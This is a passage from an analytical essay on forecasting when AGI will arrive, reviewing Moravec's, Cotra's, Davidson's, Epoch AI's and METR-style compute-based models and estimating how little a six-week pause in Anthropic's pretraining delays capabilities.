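The complaint that scaling draws resources away from other ideas is stronger about people than about money. Investors who paid for data centres would mostly not have funded university research on other designs, so the money was largely new. Talented researchers are scarcer, and one who joins a team improving a chatbot is not exploring other approaches. AAAI's panel notes that more and more researchers work in companies because the hardware is there, and asks whether academics need much larger compute budgets. Many academics will need them if Barnett's trend continues and new methods keep taking more compute to develop.

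Unfashionable ideas are well funded by historical standards, however. SSI had raised $3 billion by late 2025 without a product. That would have paid for Goertzel's CogPrime 120 times over, and it is about seven times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, before adjusting for inflation. AMI Labs and several other start-ups are pursuing world models or reinforcement learning as alternatives to language models, and Google DeepMind is also working on world models. Patel pointed out that OpenAI alone spends more on experiments in a year than SSI has raised in total. So the alternatives may have far more money than before but still only a small share of the total.

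Famous founders attract most of that funding, so arguably little has changed for researchers without Sutskever's or LeCun's reputation. Prizes help a few of them. The 2026 ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million and drew 708 papers, up from 90 the year before. That is a lot of research for the price of a few dozen advanced chips, though most of it concerned one kind of puzzle.

Nobody can check Chollet's estimate that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. But results on his own test, ARC-AGI-3, count against it. He said in advance that rapid gains on the test would be progress towards AGI, and the systems that made those gains grew out of the language models he had described as an off-ramp. He could reply that the field would have made those gains sooner if researchers had pursued a wider range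 of ideas.

The contest also produced some evidence that researchers outside the large companies can still compete. The winner on ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen, worked with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit group in Vienna. According to the group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. It scored about as well as Opus 5 had in July, although the two may not have faced the same puzzles. Small groups can do this partly because richer organisations train large models and give them away. These models help researchers who want to improve a language model, but they are much less useful to a university group that wants to train a different kind of system from scratch.

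## How well have forecasts of AGI from compute done?

Some forecasters set aside the question of missing ideas and treat the arrival of AGI as a matter of arithmetic. They estimate how much compute AGI needs, project when someone will be able to afford it, and read off a date. If compute grows by a constant factor each year,

years to wait = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

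If AGI needs a million times the effective compute of current models, and effective compute grows 12x a year, as in the first section's worked example, the wait is about five and a half years. This is 6 orders of magnitude divided by about 1.08 a year. If AGI needs ten times more compute than the forecast assumed, it comes about eleven months late. If effective compute grows by half as many orders of magnitude a year as expected, the wait doubles.

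### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. As Moravec explains in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), a retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

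1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

The second step is the weaker one. Moravec compared the sizes of the retina and the brain, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would have given him 1 million MIPS. He also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating each neuron would take much more computing power.

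In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Hippke's later experiment undermines this check, because Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, which by the same reasoning implies that Kasparov's efficiency was about one part in 1.5 million.

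Moravec's hardware projection was very good. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, when computing power per dollar was rising a thousandfold every ten years. At that rate, personal computers would have reached 100 million MIPS in 2017, but Moravec more cautiously expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for $1,600 in 2022, performs about 80 trillion operations a second, or roughly 80 million MIPS, though only on highly parallel work such as running neural networks.

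Moravec expected human-level AI later than the hardware for it. *Robot*, which contains these estimates, forecast robots with humanlike reasoning by about 2040, so it is too early to grade that forecast. The hardware date would already have failed as a forecast of AGI on supercomputers. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005, and nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Moravec had predicted that nobody would try, because physicists needed such machines and millions of people could already do the thinking inexpensively.

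Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is also only for running a mind, and he underestimated the compute needed to train one. He imagined factories training robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, then copying the result. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain would take about 160 years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4.

### Cotra's biological anchors

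In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same method to training. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her first steps, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, were to estimate how much computation a human brain does, estimate how much training compute a neural network of similar power would need with 2020 methods, and adjust for algorithmic progress.

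Nobody knew the training requirement, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, the "anchors" of her report. The lowest was the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. In between were brain-sized networks that had to learn tasks with a horizon of seconds, hours or years. (A horizon here is roughly how long the network has to act before anyone can tell how well it did, which is related to METR's measure but not the same.)

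The lowest anchor was too low, at least for the methods developers use. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years. OpenAI used roughly that many to train GPT-3, which was not AGI.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In early 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* why the report's forecast now looks twenty years too late when so many of its assumptions held up. His answer relies on John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's successor model with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year.

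According to Alexander, Cotra's report places AGI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. The table divides that distance by four growth rates, starting from 2020. The 2.8x for compute follows from the other two published figures.

| Growth rates used | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecasts | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 2042 |
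| Compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 2032 |

Cotra's median is later than the date in the first row because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually. The table still supports Alexander's main point, that her estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on that estimate. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding for AlexNet, about 1.7x a year, and lowered it. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

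Alexander is too confident that the right figure is 3x. Whitfill's correction for selection bias would bring Epoch AI's estimate down to about 1.13x, below Cotra's. If the correction is right, effective compute grew more slowly than Alexander thinks, and the impressive progress since 2020 would suggest that Cotra's compute requirement was too high.

In Cotra's model, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second, so a one-year horizon requires 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute than a one-second horizon, or more than 13 years of growth at the rate she assumed. Alexander also plays down this difference, arguing that it hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude. He is right that her date barely changes with only the anchor for a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days, but the date then depends on a single guess,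 and averaging across the anchors adds very little.

The larger problem is that nobody has built AGI yet, so we can't check estimates of how much compute AGI requires against data, as we can with the growth rates. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030, and Alexander notes that this matches "the current vibes". Matching opinions held in 2026 is a much weaker test of a forecast than matching an actual event.

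### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole method was wrong. He did not trust quantities taken from biology to predict what a computer would need. He expected researchers to find a new paradigm that no allowance for algorithmic progress could capture, much as people could build aeroplanes by 1920 that no amount of money could have produced in 1900. If existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find something better first.

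Alexander replies that by early 2026 no such shift had happened and the scaling laws had mostly held. He thinks the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 changed the trend noticeably, but too little to matter on Cotra's scale. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's. That could happen either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first happened.

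*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the point about reasoning models. These models improved mainly by using more inference compute, which changes how capability depends on training compute, and Cotra's method relied on that relationship staying the same. One commenter answers that the boost gave "2 years of progress in AI for nearly free" but cannot continue, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter may be right about the limit, but anyone forecasting in 2020 from training compute alone would have missed the gain and expected more from GPT-4.5 than from o1.

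The same essay explains when rough estimates work. If a calculation has five inputs and each is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. This fails if one input is unrelated to what is being estimated. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have almost no bearing on how to train an AI. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out. The essay compares this to an economist giving equal weight to the Second Coming and an alien landing in a growth forecast, which would leave readers little reason to trust the rest of the forecast.

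A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer beforehand. By this account, if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have estimated some other input differently to keep the date respectable. This is hard to test. Cotra's smaller errors all pushed the date in the same direction, which fits the suggestion, but a handful of errors can do that by chance.

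Yudkowsky's own record is even harder to grade. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and the nearest thing he has to a dated forecast is a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030. Cotra, by contrast, published her numbers, so other people could find and correct the mistake in them.

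### Davidson's models and their successors

In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should expect who knew only how much research had already gone into AGI. He treated each year since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. Suppose the first year had a chance of 1 in 300. After 65 failures, the chance of success at some point in the next 15 years is

15 ÷ (300 + 65 + 15) ≈ 4%.

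He also tried counting each fixed percentage increase in researchers or compute as a trial. Because both were growing quickly, more trials fall in the coming years, which raises the chance of AGI in those years. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036. This model is close to a formal version of the claim that growth in resources predicts faster progress. But he deliberately left out how capable AI already was, though GPT-3 existed when he published it, so the model makes sense only as a starting point before looking at any systems.

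Davidson's 2023 model went back to compute requirements like Cotra's and added AI that speeds up AI research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. This automation adds to research effort, which raises efficiency through a version of the economists' formula, and higher efficiency lets AI do still more tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

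In 2023, Epoch AI tried to forecast transformative AI without comparing models to the brain. It used Chinchilla's scaling law to estimate when a model's writing would be so close to an expert's that a judge would need to read something like a whole scientific paper to tell them apart. The median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The year 2025 has passed without transformative AI, which is unsurprising given that the forecast put the chance at 10%.

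That requirement was calculated with the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the old constants, halving the gap between a model and a perfect predictor takes about 90 times the compute, and with the new ones about 50. The correction would lower the requirement for any model that must be nearly perfect. The calculation also used an even less certain estimate of how much worse people are than an ideal judge at spotting the difference. Epoch AI polled its own staff for that estimate, and their answers ranged from about 10 to 290 times.

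Later models share this sensitivity. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but its date could still be wrong.

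### If compute slows down

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask the narrower question of how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly. They derive their answer in three steps.

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. If γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, then growth in horizon = γ × (growth in A + growth in C).
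2. Algorithmic efficiency follows the economists' formula with experiment compute, E, as the only input. In the long run, growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E.
3. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, g, then growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

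In those years the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3x a year. At that rate, going from a two-hour horizon to a month of work, about 167 hours, would take 6.4 doublings, or a little under four years. If the logarithm of compute grew half as fast, each doubling would take 14 months and the wait would be about seven and a half years. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually almost stop growing too. That slowdown is more severe than in the first section's worked example, where methods kept improving without more compute.

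The empirical test is modest, covering only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share a training method but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each series of results, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues say that other theories would predict the same pattern.

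They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, for reasons like those in the section on spending. In the model, AI then reaches a one-month horizon with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

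The model leaves out research labour, human or artificial, so it rules out progress driven by software alone. If AI agents can improve algorithms without a matching increase in experiments, progress will be faster than the model forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before such a feedback loop starts.

Progress in 2026 was already too fast for the simple version to explain. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every four months, and a colleague estimated every four and a half, which works out to growth of 6x to 8x a year. The third step above implies that the logarithm of research compute should have been growing about 1.6 to 1.75 times as fast as it did before 2025. But at OpenAI, the company whose data the model uses, spending on research compute rose by only about 60%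 in 2025, according to rough press figures.

Anthropic's spending growth did not increase enough to match METR's finding that the company's progress became 1.9 times as fast. Its total compute spending had already been growing 4x a year, so that growth would have had to rise to about 14x a year. Its spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026.

AI labour is the most likely reason for the misfit. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the formula. With this change, faster growth in labour raises the horizon even if compute grows at its old rate. Research agents could supply that labour. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast remain untested because compute growth has not slowed yet. A slowdown would also affect research agents.

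### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the later start delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

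AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme views of such a pause. In one, a laboratory resumes training at its old pace, so a six-week pause delays it by six weeks. In the other, it catches up with where it would have been, because methods and chips kept improving during the pause. An estimate of two to three days' delay from a 42-day pause is very close to the second view.

The main reason is that research continues while the big run waits. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep improving methods, and the chips set aside for the run can do other work. When the run starts in January, it can use any improvements found in the meantime. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats a laboratory's best model as a stock of effective training compute that grows as computers run and software improves. A late start slightly reduces one of the flows into that stock, and later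 runs soon add far more than was lost.

The first section's worked example gives a similar figure. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a laboratory with that split left those chips idle for six weeks, it would lose about 1.2% of a year's research compute. Treat that as a 1.2% cut in the level of compute, and every later milestone moves back by

log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.988) ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.005 years, or about two days.

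The AI Futures Project's model works differently, so the close match is partly luck. But both calculations depend on the same logarithm, which means that a small loss of compute causes only a short delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same point about larger cuts, arguing that American laboratories could give up a big share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect.

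Slowing the use of AI in research would have a larger effect, because it would delay each new model's use in building the next one. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

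The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic's, so it has some reason to stress how little a short one achieves. Its forecast dates are also unstable. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The gap between two runs of the same forecasting model should vary less than the dates, but it still depends on assumptions about how much agents can do without a new base model.

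According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company could lose a good part of a lead of a few months by starting one training run late, even if dangerous capabilities arrived in almost the same week as they would have otherwise.
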